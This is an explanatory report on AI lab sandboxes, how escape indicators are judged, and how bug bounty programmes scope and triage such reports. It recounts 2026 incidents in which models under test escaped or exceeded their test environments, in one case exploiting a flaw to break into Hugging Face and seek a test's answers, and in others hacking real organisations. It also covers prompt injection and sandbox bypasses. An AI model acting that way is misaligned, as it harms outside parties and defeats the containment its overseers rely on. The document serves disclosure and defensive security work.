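# Reports of possible sandbox escapes at AI labs and how bug bounty programmes handle them

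## What is an AI lab's sandbox, and what counts as a sign that it could be escaped?

AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta build models that write and run code. Many of these models now work as agents, which pursue a goal by opening files, running programs and using websites over many steps, often with nobody watching each step. The labs run such code inside a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the code or the agent from reaching other systems. Like all software, sandboxes have flaws, and people outside the labs sometimes come across signs of one. The usual place to report it is a bug bounty programme, a standing offer to pay outsiders who report security flaws under published rules.

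The outcome of a report of a possible sandbox escape depends a good deal on which sandbox it concerns, because AI labs use the word for quite different things.

### What a sandbox is for

Sandboxing is older than AI agents. *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, includes a definition from 2000 that gives the example of a Java applet, a small program that ran inside a web page. A sandboxed program can use only the resources someone has authorised, and these usually exclude most of the computer's files and its network connection.

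The worry with an applet was who had written it, but an AI agent adds other worries. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account from May 2026, lists three: a user may direct the agent to do harm, an attacker may give it hidden instructions, or the model may do something harmful that nobody asked for. Anthropic has seen its Claude models "helpfully" leave a sandbox to finish a task.

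Human approval is the obvious alternative to a sandbox, but it works badly. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users for permission at each step. Users approved roughly 93% of the requests, and the more requests they saw, the less attention they paid to each. Putting a sandbox around the agent let Anthropic cut the number of requests by 84%. A working sandbox restricts the agent even if the user isn't paying attention or the model behaves badly. People relax their other checks when they rely on a sandbox, which makes a flaw in it more serious.

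### Three kinds of sandbox

When a user asks ChatGPT or Claude to work through a spreadsheet, the model may write a program and run it in a *hosted sandbox*, which the lab operates. Anthropic gives each Claude session a separate container, an isolated workspace with its own temporary files. OpenAI provides developers with a similar workspace for their own agents, and runs a cloud version of Codex, its coding agent, in containers that it manages. None of this code runs on the user's computer, so a failure would mainly hurt the lab and its other customers. Anthropic says its sandbox is meant to protect its own infrastructure and keep customers safe from one another. Any user can have the model run code and look around inside a hosted sandbox, but only the lab can see what is outside it.

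A *local sandbox* runs on the user's own computer and confines an agent working there. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, the documentation for Codex, describes limits on which files the agent can change and whether its commands can use the network. OpenAI keeps these limits separate from the approval policy, which decides when the agent must stop and ask before going past them. Users can widen the limits or switch them off, so an agent that accesses files across the disk after being granted full access is not evidence of a flaw. Anthropic went further with Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, which runs in a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside the real one) and sees little beyond the folder the user has picked. If a local sandbox fails, the user's files, passwords or employer's source code are at risk. Outsiders can study this kind of sandbox best because they have both the sandbox and the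 computer it protects. Anthropic has also published the code of Claude Code's sandbox.

An *internal sandbox* is where a lab trains its models and tests them before release, and customers have no access to it. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes OpenAI's internal sandbox as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that carry out the actions a model requests, with no internet access for some tasks. Labs often test hacking ability with the usual safeguards off, to measure what the model can do without them. A sandbox failure endangers the lab's research systems and, if the model gets online, anyone else. The only outsiders who can observe a failure are testing firms that work with the lab and, if they notice, the owners of the systems the model reaches.

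Organisations do not always notice when an AI model breaks into their systems. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, detected an intrusion and disclosed it on July 16 in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which reported that an autonomous AI agent had carried it out from end to end. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own models four days later. By contrast, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that the company's models had broken into three organisations, and that neither of the two it had managed to reach had detected anything.

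### The incidents of summer 2026

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that models under test had reached real outside systems. OpenAI (2026) announced on July 21 that several of its models had broken into Hugging Face to look for the answers to a test of hacking skill. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models got online by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in third-party software there. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and reported three incidents on July 30. Its models had reached the internet without having to break out, because a misconfiguration had left the test environment connected while the instructions told the model that it was not. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. Meta disclosed its incident on August 5, and Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks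 another company during testing* (2026) attributed it to a configuration error too. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, OpenAI models that had internet access by mistake also hacked a real site whose name matched that of an invented company in the exercise.

An exploited flaw and a connection left open by mistake are different failures that need different repairs. OpenAI reported a specific vulnerability to the software's maker. Anthropic had no such vulnerability to report, so it had to check its test environments and its arrangements with Irregular, the outside firm that built them. Irregular also worked with Meta, and told Reuters that Meta's case was the same problem as Anthropic's and involved no "sandbox escape", as The Nightly reported in *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity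 testing* (2026). Axios corrected its story *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* on the same point.

That is a narrow and debatable use of the word. If an escape means that an agent acted outside its sandbox's intended boundary, then Anthropic's models did escape, because Anthropic had meant them to be offline. The testing firm's intention is less clear. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the environments had internet access for realism, and that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures. By contrast, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, deliberately gave models internet access that same summer. Those models also targeted real people and organisations, but they had no network boundary to escape.

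How secure a sandbox was also doesn't show how well the model behaved. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning the model's disposition to act as its makers intend. In September, after a longer analysis, it changed its mind and attributed the models' conduct partly to recklessness and to biased reasoning about whether their targets were real.

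### From an odd observation to a demonstrated escape

Outside researchers rarely have evidence as strong as a break-in at Hugging Face. The evidence they submit to a bounty programme can fall at any of four levels of strength.

The weakest sign is something inside the sandbox that the reporter did not expect to find there. In January 2026, the programmer Simon Willison described new abilities in ChatGPT's hosted sandbox in *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files*. He could not find them in any documentation, but he took them for new features. A more suspicious user might have reported the same facts as a security flaw. OpenAI's bounty rules already warned against one version of that mistake in November 2024, when Willison quoted them in *OpenAI Public Bug Bounty* as saying that running code inside the sandbox is an intended feature.

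A flaw in a boundary is better evidence that a sandbox could be escaped, because the reporter can name the mistake, such as a check that runs too late or a rule that covers one route but misses another. The reporter may have found the flaw just by reading the code, without trying to exploit it.

The next sign is a bypass that the researcher has reproduced on their own machine, which puts nobody else at risk. The researcher sets up the agent and its sandbox and shows the agent doing something the sandbox should have stopped, such as changing a file outside its folder.

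The strongest sign of an escape is an action on something that belongs to someone else, such as the lab's servers, another customer's data, or a third party's website. This evidence is the hardest to dismiss, but deliberately collecting it could also do the most harm.

An escape indicator is an observation suggesting that code or an agent could leave the sandbox, or has left it. Demonstrating an escape requires reproducing the bypass and showing evidence that the code or agent acted outside the sandbox. A persuasive analysis of a flaw is therefore still an indicator, however likely it is to be right.

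A researcher who finds a flaw in a local sandbox can test at home whether it allows an escape. Researchers can't reproduce a lab's servers at home, so the next step after finding a flaw in a hosted sandbox is to act on a system that belongs to the lab. Many reports about hosted sandboxes probably stop before that step. With internal sandboxes, evidence of an escape can even come before anyone identifies the flaw. Hugging Face started with proof that something had acted on its systems, but did not know whose sandbox it had come from.

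People inside a lab can also misjudge how serious a sign is. In late May 2026, an OpenAI team saw that an agent had internet access it was not supposed to have. In early July, the company rebuilt the affected software after an outage and restarted its tests. By its own account, it still had not understood what the access meant for containment.

A flaw can count as a vulnerability before anyone demonstrates an escape. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) govern CVEs, the public identifiers that let users and security tools track individual vulnerabilities. They define a vulnerability as a weakness that "can be exploited" to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a product. The body that assigns the identifier needs only "reasonable evidence" that a vulnerability exists. Behaviour with no effect on security should not qualify, which rules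 out most odd observations. Bounty programmes can require more than this before they pay.

### One report, from filing to advisory

In a hypothetical example, a researcher named Joan uses an AI lab's coding agent on her laptop and works out that in certain conditions it could change files outside the folder she gave it.

Before testing further, Joan reads the programme's rules. They set out its scope, meaning which products and kinds of flaw it accepts or refuses. They also offer safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who test in good faith and follow the rules. If the lab had only a vulnerability disclosure programme, Joan would still have a channel and rules for reporting, but no promise of payment. She decides to report privately and give the lab time for a fix before the public hears of it, which is called coordinated vulnerability disclosure.

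Her report now enters triage, the first assessment of whether it is real, new, in scope and serious. Many companies leave the first pass to a bounty platform such as HackerOne. A HackerOne analyst explains in the company's *The View from the Other Side* that a triage team checks each report for clients that pay for the service and filters out the weak ones. The client then does its own check. At the software company GitLab, the written procedure *HackerOne Process* has staff review the platform's check, ask whether the report is a duplicate or describes an intended feature, score its severity and set a due date for the repair.

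Joan's first version only argues that the flaw exists. The analyst marks it "Needs More Info", the status in HackerOne's *Report States* for a report that the team cannot yet reproduce or whose impact the reporter has not shown. In effect, the analyst is asking for a demonstration rather than an indicator. If Joan let 30 days pass, the platform would automatically close the report as informative. She reproduces the bypass on a spare laptop and sends the evidence. The report moves to "Triaged", which on HackerOne means that the flaw is confirmed and live. The platform matters when comparing timelines, because at Bugcrowd, a rival, "Triaged" means only that a submission may be valid and needs another look.

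Her report could have ended in several other ways. HackerOne attaches points to most of them, which go towards a researcher's public standing:

| Closing status on HackerOne | What it means | Change in reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | The company has fixed the flaw | +7 |
| Informative | The information is valid but needs no action; often an out-of-scope report or a risk the company accepts | None |
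| Duplicate | The company already knew of the flaw, or one fix covers several reports | +2, 0 or −5, depending on the original report |
| Not Applicable | The report contains no valid, reproducible issue and shows no security consequence | −5 |
| Spam | The report describes no legitimate vulnerability, or is abusive or incomprehensible | −10 |

Bugcrowd sorts unsuccessful submissions into more categories, with separate labels for those that are out of scope and those its staff cannot reproduce. It counts submissions labelled "Informational" as valid but still rejects them.

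The lab writes a fix, Joan confirms that it works, and the report is closed as resolved. Under the CVE rules, the organisation responsible for the product's identifiers should publish a flaw and assign it a CVE if it could do significant harm, or if people outside the company need to act on it. Joan's flaw meets the second condition because each user has to install the update. So the lab obtains a CVE and publishes a security advisory, a notice of which versions the flaw affected and what users should do. If the lab had instead made a silent fix, by including the repair in a routine update without announcing it, users who put off updates would not have known that they had a reason to install this one quickly.

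A real report about Codex ended much as Joan's did. GitHub's *Codex has sandbox bypass due to bug in path configuration logic* (2025), an advisory dated September 19, 2025, describes an error in how the local sandbox set the limits of the agent's workspace. The error let the agent write files and run commands outside the user's folder, but network access stayed blocked. The advisory lists a high severity rating, a CVE, and the affected and repaired versions, and it credits Tzanko Matev of Codetracer with reporting the flaw. It does not record how far Matev went in demonstrating it.

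Flaws in the other two kinds of sandbox leave less of a public record. Users have nothing to install when a lab repairs a hosted sandbox, so the case for a CVE depends mostly on how much harm the flaw could have done, though the CVE rules forbid refusing one merely because the product is a cloud service or an AI system. For an internal sandbox, the rules advise against a CVE because the product was never publicly available. A third-party component inside it can still have one, but the public learns about flaws in the lab's own part only if the lab, or the owner of a system its model reached, publishes something about them.

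## What do the labs' bounty programmes accept and refuse?

Joan's report led to an advisory partly because the lab's rules covered the product in which she found the flaw. Many observations about sandboxes don't clearly fall under any one programme. A single lab may run several programmes with different rules, so a report that qualifies for one may not qualify for another. OpenAI has one programme for security flaws, one for safety problems and a private one for biology. Google has separate rules for AI products, abuse, its cloud business and everything else.

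### Escape from a hosted sandbox

OpenAI has the most specific rule about hosted sandboxes. Under the November 2024 wording that Willison quoted, running code inside ChatGPT's Python sandbox is out of scope because it is an intended feature. Researchers who think they have run code outside the sandbox must attach specified output identifying the machine's operating system and version. OpenAI published an example of this output from inside the sandbox, along with two other signs that the code is still running there, so researchers can compare before filing.

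The rule deals with reports from newcomers who understandably mistake running programs in ChatGPT's sandbox for a break-in. The sandbox looks like an ordinary web server from the inside, and a stranger who could run any program on an ordinary server would have broken in. A triage analyst who has the identification can dismiss such a report in seconds.

The rule covers only claims to have run code outside the sandbox, though. A researcher who found a way to read another customer's file from inside the sandbox, without running anything on the machine that holds it, would have no identification to attach, even though this would be a serious failure of the boundary. Such a report would presumably fall under OpenAI's general rules on access to data. The rule's wording is also two years old. OpenAI has given the sandbox new abilities since then, and it may have changed the rule or the identification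 too.

Anthropic's bounty programme covers vulnerabilities in the company's "infrastructure and code", which should include a sandbox escape onto its servers, although Anthropic does not mention sandboxes in its rules of May 7, 2026. Researchers must submit a working proof of concept, which demonstrates that the flaw does what they claim, and steps that Anthropic's staff can reproduce. Anthropic may close theoretical reports from scanners or AI tools as Not Applicable, which lowers the researcher's reputation score. An escape indicator alone is therefore unlikely to earn a bounty. Anthropic also treats flaws in a research preview or beta as non-core for the first month, so flaws in a new agent's sandbox rank lower when outsiders first get to examine it.

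Google has no single rule for this case. A March 2025 version of Google's *Cloud Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* lists server-side code execution as a common example of a qualifying flaw, if it substantially affects the confidentiality or integrity of user data. A hosted sandbox escape could fit that description. Google's general rules of February 2025 cover a different kind of sandbox, the web domains where it isolates untrusted content. Running a script there is not a bug unless the researcher can show an impact on sensitive user data. OpenAI's rule rests on the same idea, that running code in a place built for untrusted code does not by itself prove a bug. But OpenAI's test depends on where the code ran, so a researcher might pass it without going near anyone's data. Google's standard, if it applied to an AI sandbox, would also require an effect on user data.

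In October 2025 Google added a bounty programme for AI products. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists its categories, which include harmful "rogue actions" by an AI system, leaks of sensitive data, theft of a model's parameters and attacks that cross from one account to another. None is specifically for sandbox escapes, so a reporter would have to show that the escape led to one of those results or rely on a last category that Google judges at its discretion.

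0din, an outside bounty programme that covers models from several companies, including Anthropic and Amazon, explicitly pays for ways to exploit a model's ability to run code or use tools "to escape its sandbox".

### Bypass of a coding agent's sandbox

For coding agents the labs have written more detailed rules, and several of them depend on which settings the user has chosen.

Two OpenAI bounty programmes cover Codex. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) lists it as a core product in the security programme, which now pays extra for high-quality reports. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* lists it among the agents covered by the safety programme. Being a core product does not guarantee a quick fix for every bypass. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and passes them to vendors,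 reported a bypass to OpenAI in February 2026 and published it in April as *(0Day) OpenAI Codex Sandbox Escape Vulnerability* (2026). The initiative uses the "0Day" label for flaws that have no fix.

Anthropic's rules contain two notes on Claude Code. The first concerns ways around the prompt that asks the user's permission before the agent runs a command. Anthropic is working on a general fix for these and still welcomes reports of them, but will probably close a report as a duplicate if the planned fix would cover it. The second note concerns a mode in which the user lets the agent edit files without asking. In that mode Claude Code can change any file in its working folder, and other software on the computer may then run some of those files. Anthropic considers this the responsibility of the user who chose the mode, not a vulnerability. Some users might well call it an escape, since an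 edit inside the folder can have effects outside it.

Both notes are about approvals, and Claude Code's sandbox is a separate protection. Anthropic's bounty programme also accepts reports about the sandbox. SecurityWeek reported that a researcher named Guan submitted a bypass of the sandbox's network limits through HackerOne, and that Anthropic marked the report as a duplicate.

Google draws a similar line for its coding agent Antigravity. In *XSS in Firebase Studio (Awarded $7500, Deprecated)*, security researcher ndevtk (2026) quotes a sentence from Google's known issues page in which Google asks for a report if the problem occurs with automatic command execution switched off. This implies that Google already knows about the same behaviour with the setting on and doesn't want more reports of it. According to SecurityWeek, Google's AI programme also covers Jules, another of its coding agents,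 in the "standard" tier, one step below the Gemini apps.

Judging a bypass against the user's settings is reasonable, but it works less well when the user did not understand what a setting allowed. A report about such a misunderstanding is a complaint about design or documentation. Anthropic may pay $100 for such a report if it leads the company to describe a security risk in its documentation.

### OpenAI's separate programme for safety problems

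On March 25, 2026, OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that could cause real harm but don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. Its first category covers risks from agents, including prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text where an agent will read it, such as on a web page, and the agent obeys the text as if it came from the user. OpenAI accepts a report if the planted text makes a victim's agent take a harmful action or leak sensitive information at least 50% of the time.

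OpenAI also accepts reports of its agents performing forbidden actions at scale on OpenAI's website. Reports of other potentially harmful actions by an agent qualify if the reporter can point to plausible and material harm. OpenAI accepts reports of leaks of its proprietary information and of ways to bypass account restrictions as well.

The 50% rule may be less strict in practice than in the announcement. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* quotes the programme's page as accepting "partial or probabilistic exploits if the result is still high impact", provided the researcher proves that the result was not a fluke. The post still calls 50% far too high, because a flaw that works only once can do substantial damage.

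The threshold has some merit for engineers, who have to find out whether their repair worked. If an attack succeeds half the time, five failures in a row after the repair are good evidence, since the odds of that happening by luck are about 3%. If the attack succeeds 2% of the time, the engineers need around 150 failed attempts to be equally sure. However, an attacker can also try 150 times, or plant the text where 150 agents will read it. A flaw with a low success rate therefore takes more runs to study but can still be dangerous, and OpenAI can do the extra runs more easily than a volunteer can.

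OpenAI's security bounty excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, but the company handles some of them in private campaigns. In July 2026, it turned one of these campaigns into a standing programme for "universal" jailbreaks that get a model to answer a fixed set of biosafety questions (OpenAI, 2026). Researchers must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic also excludes jailbreaks from its security bounty and asks people to email them to a separate address.

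OpenAI's safety and security teams triage submissions to the safety programme and can move reports between the company's two public programmes, so a reporter does not have to choose the right one. Reports of access beyond a user's authorised permissions belong in the security programme, so most sandbox bypasses should end up there. The transfer also changes what the researcher has to prove. For a prompt injection, the safety programme requires evidence of how often the model follows the injected instructions, while in the security programme the success rate matters less than showing that the attack got past the security boundary.

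### Internal training and test environments

Anthropic's bounty rules do not mention the environments in which it trains and tests models, and the phrase "infrastructure and code" could include or exclude them. Anthropic (2026) closed its unpaid vulnerability disclosure programme on May 7 and directed reports to the bounty. The closed programme had a more specific scope. It covered internet-facing systems and excluded any that a contractor or other third party owned, operated or controlled. An internal sandbox normally isn't internet-facing, and the outside firm Irregular had built the test environments involved in Anthropic's incidents. A report about those environments would probably have been out of scope on one ground or the other, even though the policy covered misconfigurations, which caused the incidents.

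OpenAI's safety programme covers its products, and a model being tested before release is not yet a product. OpenAI also invites outsiders to help test its own systems. On November 2, 2026, it announced an internal "security sprint" in which researchers from Cathedral, a security company, would work alongside its staff, using OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses. It said the aim was to test and strengthen its systems in general.

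The labs' published rules give the least guidance on the sandboxes that hold unreleased models. The summer's incidents all began in these sandboxes, and their failures did more damage to outsiders in 2026 than those of any other kind. Labs have good reason not to invite the public to attack these machines, and a public bounty would attract few useful reports because hardly anyone outside the labs can see them.

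### What 264 companies' policies cover

The labs' rules are unusually detailed for the industry. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for a reporting channel at 264 companies that sell products with substantial AI capabilities, drawn from nine product lists published by the research firm Gartner. They collected 168 policies and contact notices. They then closely read the policies of the 48 companies that mentioned AI flaws and traced how those policies had changed since 2018. Two researchers independently coded a sample of 100 passages and mostly agreed.

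Of the 264 companies, 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities, 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% had a disclosure programme without payment, and the rest offered little more than a contact address. Only 18% mentioned AI risks. Among companies that provide models, 48% mentioned AI flaws and only 8% had no reporting channel.

Piao and colleagues also counted how often the policies put each type of flaw in or out of scope. These are some of the types they counted:

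| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Authorisation | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Data poisoning (corrupting what a model learns from) | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| System integrity | 5 | 1 | 83% |
| Adversarial examples (inputs crafted to mislead a model) | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
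| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The percentages are shares of the mentions of each type, and most policies mention none of them. The 100% acceptance rate for data-access flaws is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it comes from only nine policies. Still, the pattern is fairly clear. Companies usually accept flaws they describe by what an attacker could reach or change, with 91% of those mentions in scope. They are more likely to refuse flaws they describe by what the model said. The count has no separate row for sandbox escape, but it belongs in the first group.

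Eight companies said they refused flaws because the reporter could show no real impact, which was the most common reason. Seven said the supposed attack was expected behaviour, and five said nobody could reproduce it reliably. Companies could raise all three objections to an escape indicator.

The study sorts the companies into three profiles. The 46 companies in the proactive group say which AI reports they want. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, are "active supporters" that encourage such reports and explain their rules. Microsoft publishes a table of severity ratings for flaws in AI systems, and Meta excludes some problems because, it says, they "cannot consistently be reproduced". At least one of the nine explicitly accepts flaws that could "potentially break out of sandboxed interpreters", which is the closest example in the study to a rule on hosted sandboxes.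 OpenAI was in a smaller subgroup that sent AI problems to a separate, unpaid channel.

The *silent* group consists of 115 companies that have a reporting channel but have written nothing about AI. These companies may still fix AI flaws. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, was in this group, yet it had repaired a flaw that let a prompt injection run arbitrary code through its agent. The last group, *restrictive*, has 103 companies, of which 96 are included because they have no reporting channel and only seven because they explicitly refuse AI reports.

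Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 incidents from a public database and 260 academic articles. Companies tended to address AI flaws after researchers had studied them and incidents had occurred. Both the policies and the articles concentrated on technical flaws, but discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents.

That comparison is the weakest part of the study. The incident database relies on press coverage and public submissions, so it misses flaws that companies fixed quietly, and the articles came from security conferences, which favour technical topics. The researchers could not see private bounties or internal testing. They stopped collecting policies in August 2025, before Google's AI programme, OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty and Anthropic's rules of May 2026, so the study's listing of OpenAI among the companies with only a side channel is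 out of date.

### The case for a narrow scope, and the gaps it leaves

When OpenAI launched its bounty in 2023, one reason it gave for the narrow scope was that problems with a model's safety "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", as TechTarget quoted the programme's page. An engineer can correct a faulty access check, but nobody knows how to make a model refuse every harmful request. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* similarly distinguish security vulnerabilities, which need a fix, from abuse risks, which are "often inherent to product features". OpenAI has since opened its safety programme, which considers problems outside the listed categories case by case. For these, it still looks for discrete steps that would fix the problem, along with a direct path to user harm.

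The other reason for limiting scope is workload. Melissa Bischoping of the security company Tanium told SiliconANGLE (2023) that limits on scope often help a company triage and follow up on every bug, and that the company may still be working internally on whatever it excludes. AI tools have strengthened this argument, because anyone can now generate a plausible report in minutes. In July 2026, GitHub split its bounty into public and private programmes after a flood of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*).

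The first argument is a good reason to exclude jailbreaks, but it hardly applies to sandboxes, because a flaw in a boundary is usually a discrete bug. The Codex flaw that Matev reported in 2025, for example, had a specific cause, and a specific version fixed it. The workload argument does apply, since false alarms about sandboxes are easy to write and slow to check. OpenAI's identification test is a sensible answer because it filters out weak evidence and leaves genuine escapes in scope.

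Still, narrow categories are hard to separate clearly. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* reported that when Google launched its AI programme, two of its security managers admitted that the scope of its AI rewards "wasn't always clear". An agent escape can easily fall into more than one category. For example, hidden text in a document might hijack a coding agent one time in ten, and the hijacked agent might then change a file outside the user's folder. That rate is well below OpenAI's 50% threshold for prompt injections, but the same failure could make a strong report as a sandbox bypass. The sandbox should block the change however the model behaves, and the researcher may be able to show the failure every time by telling the agent directly to make the change. An experienced researcher would report the sandbox flaw separately to the security programme. A beginner might report only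 the hijacking, and the outcome would then depend on whether someone in triage notices the sandbox flaw.

Rerouting helps with that case, but not when there is no flaw in the boundary to report. For example, an agent might use a permission its user granted, with no attacker involved, to do something the user never imagined. OpenAI's safety programme could take the report if the harm were plausible and material. Anthropic's bounty covers flaws in infrastructure and code, and its email address is for safety issues and jailbreaks, so the reporter would probably have to try that address and expect no payment.

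## Why is a possible escape hard to tell from a false alarm?

A triager can check a working demonstration by running it, but a report that offers only signs of an escape is harder to judge, especially when it concerns an AI sandbox. People mostly explore a hosted sandbox by asking the model to do things in it, so much of the evidence they send is text the model wrote.

### A model's account of its own sandbox

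In spring 2023, some ChatGPT users had early access to the code interpreter, which runs Python programs in a hosted sandbox. One of them spent about 20 hours exploring it and published six rules that GPT-4, the model behind the feature, followed according to its own answers. Under these rules, it could not run system commands, could read and change files in only one folder, and carried nothing over from one conversation to the next. The user got it to break all six without much trouble. GPT-4 also answered that it couldn't make a program pause, and repeated this after the program had paused.

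The sandbox had failed six times only if GPT-4's answers were true. A person who had worked on the feature replied that neither the model nor the Python interpreter was supposed to be a security boundary. OpenAI expected users to look around and run code, as they could on a machine rented from a cloud company, and it kept nothing private there. To protect other people, it had cut the machine off from the internet and added controls outside the machine that users couldn't see. Some of GPT-4's rules were meant only to stop it from messing up the user's own workspace, and others were behaviour OpenAI was trying to remove. The user later guessed that GPT-4 had made up at least a third of its claims about its limits.

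One observation was harder to dismiss. A file from one conversation was still there in another, although GPT-4 had described the two as separate. The person from the team explained that OpenAI gave each user a single sandbox, so one user's conversations could share a disk. They agreed that this was surprising but said it didn't affect security. The same observation would have pointed to a serious flaw if the conversations had belonged to different people. The user had never noticed anyone else on the same machine, but only OpenAI knew for certain how it assigned machines to people.

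Chat transcripts can also mislead a triager because they mix real program output with the model's writing, which may include made-up output from a program that never ran. OpenAI's identification test helps only if the reporter copies what the machine returned rather than the model's version of it.

Models can be wrong about where they are running, especially if their instructions are wrong, as in Anthropic's incidents. A model's statement that it has left its sandbox, or that it can't, is therefore weak evidence.

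### A leak, or text the model made up?

Reports that a model has displayed another customer's data raise the same doubt. The barrier between customers may have failed, or the model may have invented text that looks like private data. OpenAI has received at least two such reports, with very different outcomes.

On May 29, 2025, a researcher known as requilence (2025) emailed OpenAI about a flaw that seemed to reveal replies meant for other users. The strange replies had appeared while requilence was using an OpenAI model to transcribe audio. The researcher had avoided Bugcrowd because of its confidentiality terms.

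The researcher, requilence, had considered whether the model was making the text up, but thought it wasn't because the replies were coherent, came in several languages, and sometimes referred to a question requilence had never asked. The most convincing reply was a financial analysis of an obscure company in a small country. When requilence asked ChatGPT for the same analysis without web search, it replied that it didn't have the company's financial statements. The researcher took this as proof that the analysis came from another user's session with web search switched on.

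That was a sensible test, but it compared two different situations. ChatGPT had declined to give figures it didn't have when someone asked for them directly, whereas nobody had asked the transcription model anything. OpenAI explained on July 16 that a bug had cut overlong recordings down to an empty input. The model had then started from a random fragment of text and continued it. A model that has started writing a financial report may well fill in figures it doesn't have. Most of the figures in the analysis were round numbers, and they didn't match public filings. The researcher withdrew the claim and apologised.

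OpenAI could have explained this much sooner. For nearly seven weeks requilence received only an automatic acknowledgement, and OpenAI gave its explanation the morning after requilence published a warning. There was also a real bug, but it had not exposed anyone's data, and OpenAI had fixed it before replying.

In *URGENT*, Uzonyi (2026) describes a report that a reviewer closed as not reproducible. The programme later reopened it, gave it the top priority rating, marked it as resolved and paid $2,000, but OpenAI did not confirm that the text belonged to another user. A real leak and an invented one can look identical from the outside, a problem Uzonyi calls the "Hallucination Triaging Dilemma".

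The $2,000 payment doesn't show whether Uzonyi saw someone's data or invented text. A real bug can produce invented text, as requilence's case shows, so OpenAI might have fixed and paid for a flaw that never exposed anyone's data. The top rating makes that less likely but doesn't rule it out. The first verdict, "not reproducible", was also weak evidence against a leak, because a leak may depend on what another customer is doing at that moment. In that case, a triager who repeats the reporter's actions will usually see nothing.

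In both cases the best evidence was probably in OpenAI's records of what the model had received, which neither researcher could search. Similarly, someone who reports that a model has displayed a file from outside its sandbox can show that the text appeared, but the lab has to find out whether the file exists.

### The flood of AI-generated reports

Searching records takes staff time, and in 2026 triagers had far more reports to get through. Bugcrowd's *Sloptimism is breaking any system built on human validation* attributes this to AI tools, which can write a convincing report for almost nothing, while checking one is still expensive. Writing such a report used to require understanding the code and reproducing the flaw, so a well-written report was itself some evidence that the flaw was real. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, quotes an example from Contrast Security,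 which sells security tools. An AI scan of a large application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each cost $128,000 in engineers' time.

The platforms that handle the AI labs' reports have had this problem too. Bugcrowd, which OpenAI uses, saw its queues grow by more than 334% in three weeks around March 2026. It blamed novices with AI agents, automated pipelines, and security firms that sent in weak reports from several accounts to train their own AI on the triagers' verdicts. Bugcrowd has introduced identity checks and now permanently bans accounts that farm submissions. It also reviews accounts with ten invalid reports in a row and may suspend them for 30 days.

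*Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026) reports that HackerOne, which Anthropic uses, received 130% more reports in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. HackerOne's AI agents now handle clear-cut cases, such as spam and duplicates, which make up close to half of all reports. The company says the agents are at least as accurate as its human analysts on these cases. If a researcher comments on an automatic closure, a person reviews the report. HackerOne also requires identity checks for bounty programmes.

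Some programmes stopped taking reports. HackerOne paused the Internet Bug Bounty, which covers open-source software, according to Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026). The software company Nextcloud paused its bounty in April, as reported in Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. On October 1, Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws in its open-source bounty because, it said, the "vast majority" of automated submissions were not valid (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Some earlier reports to Google contained invented explanations of how to trigger a flaw (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). Others described real coding mistakes, but in code that could never run.

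Made-up flaws may be a shrinking part of the problem, though. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. His *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) reports that only about 5% of that year's reports to curl had proved to be genuine vulnerabilities by early July. He closed curl's bounty in February 2026. By April, 15–16% of reports were genuine, even though they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate (Stenberg, 2026, *High-Quality Chaos*). By October the invented reports had practically gone. Curl had received hundreds of reports within a few months, all written with some help from AI, and *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026) describes them as typically accurate. It's not clear why Google's experience is so different, but one possible reason is that ending curl's bounty put off people hoping for quick money.

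Accurate reports can still be false alarms. Stenberg finds that AI tools, like human reporters, are bad at telling an ordinary bug from a vulnerability. This is a particular problem for sandboxes. The 2023 user was right that GPT-4 could run system commands, but this was harmless. To dismiss a report like that, a triager needs to know where the lab meant the boundary to be, because checking the reporter's observations would only confirm them.

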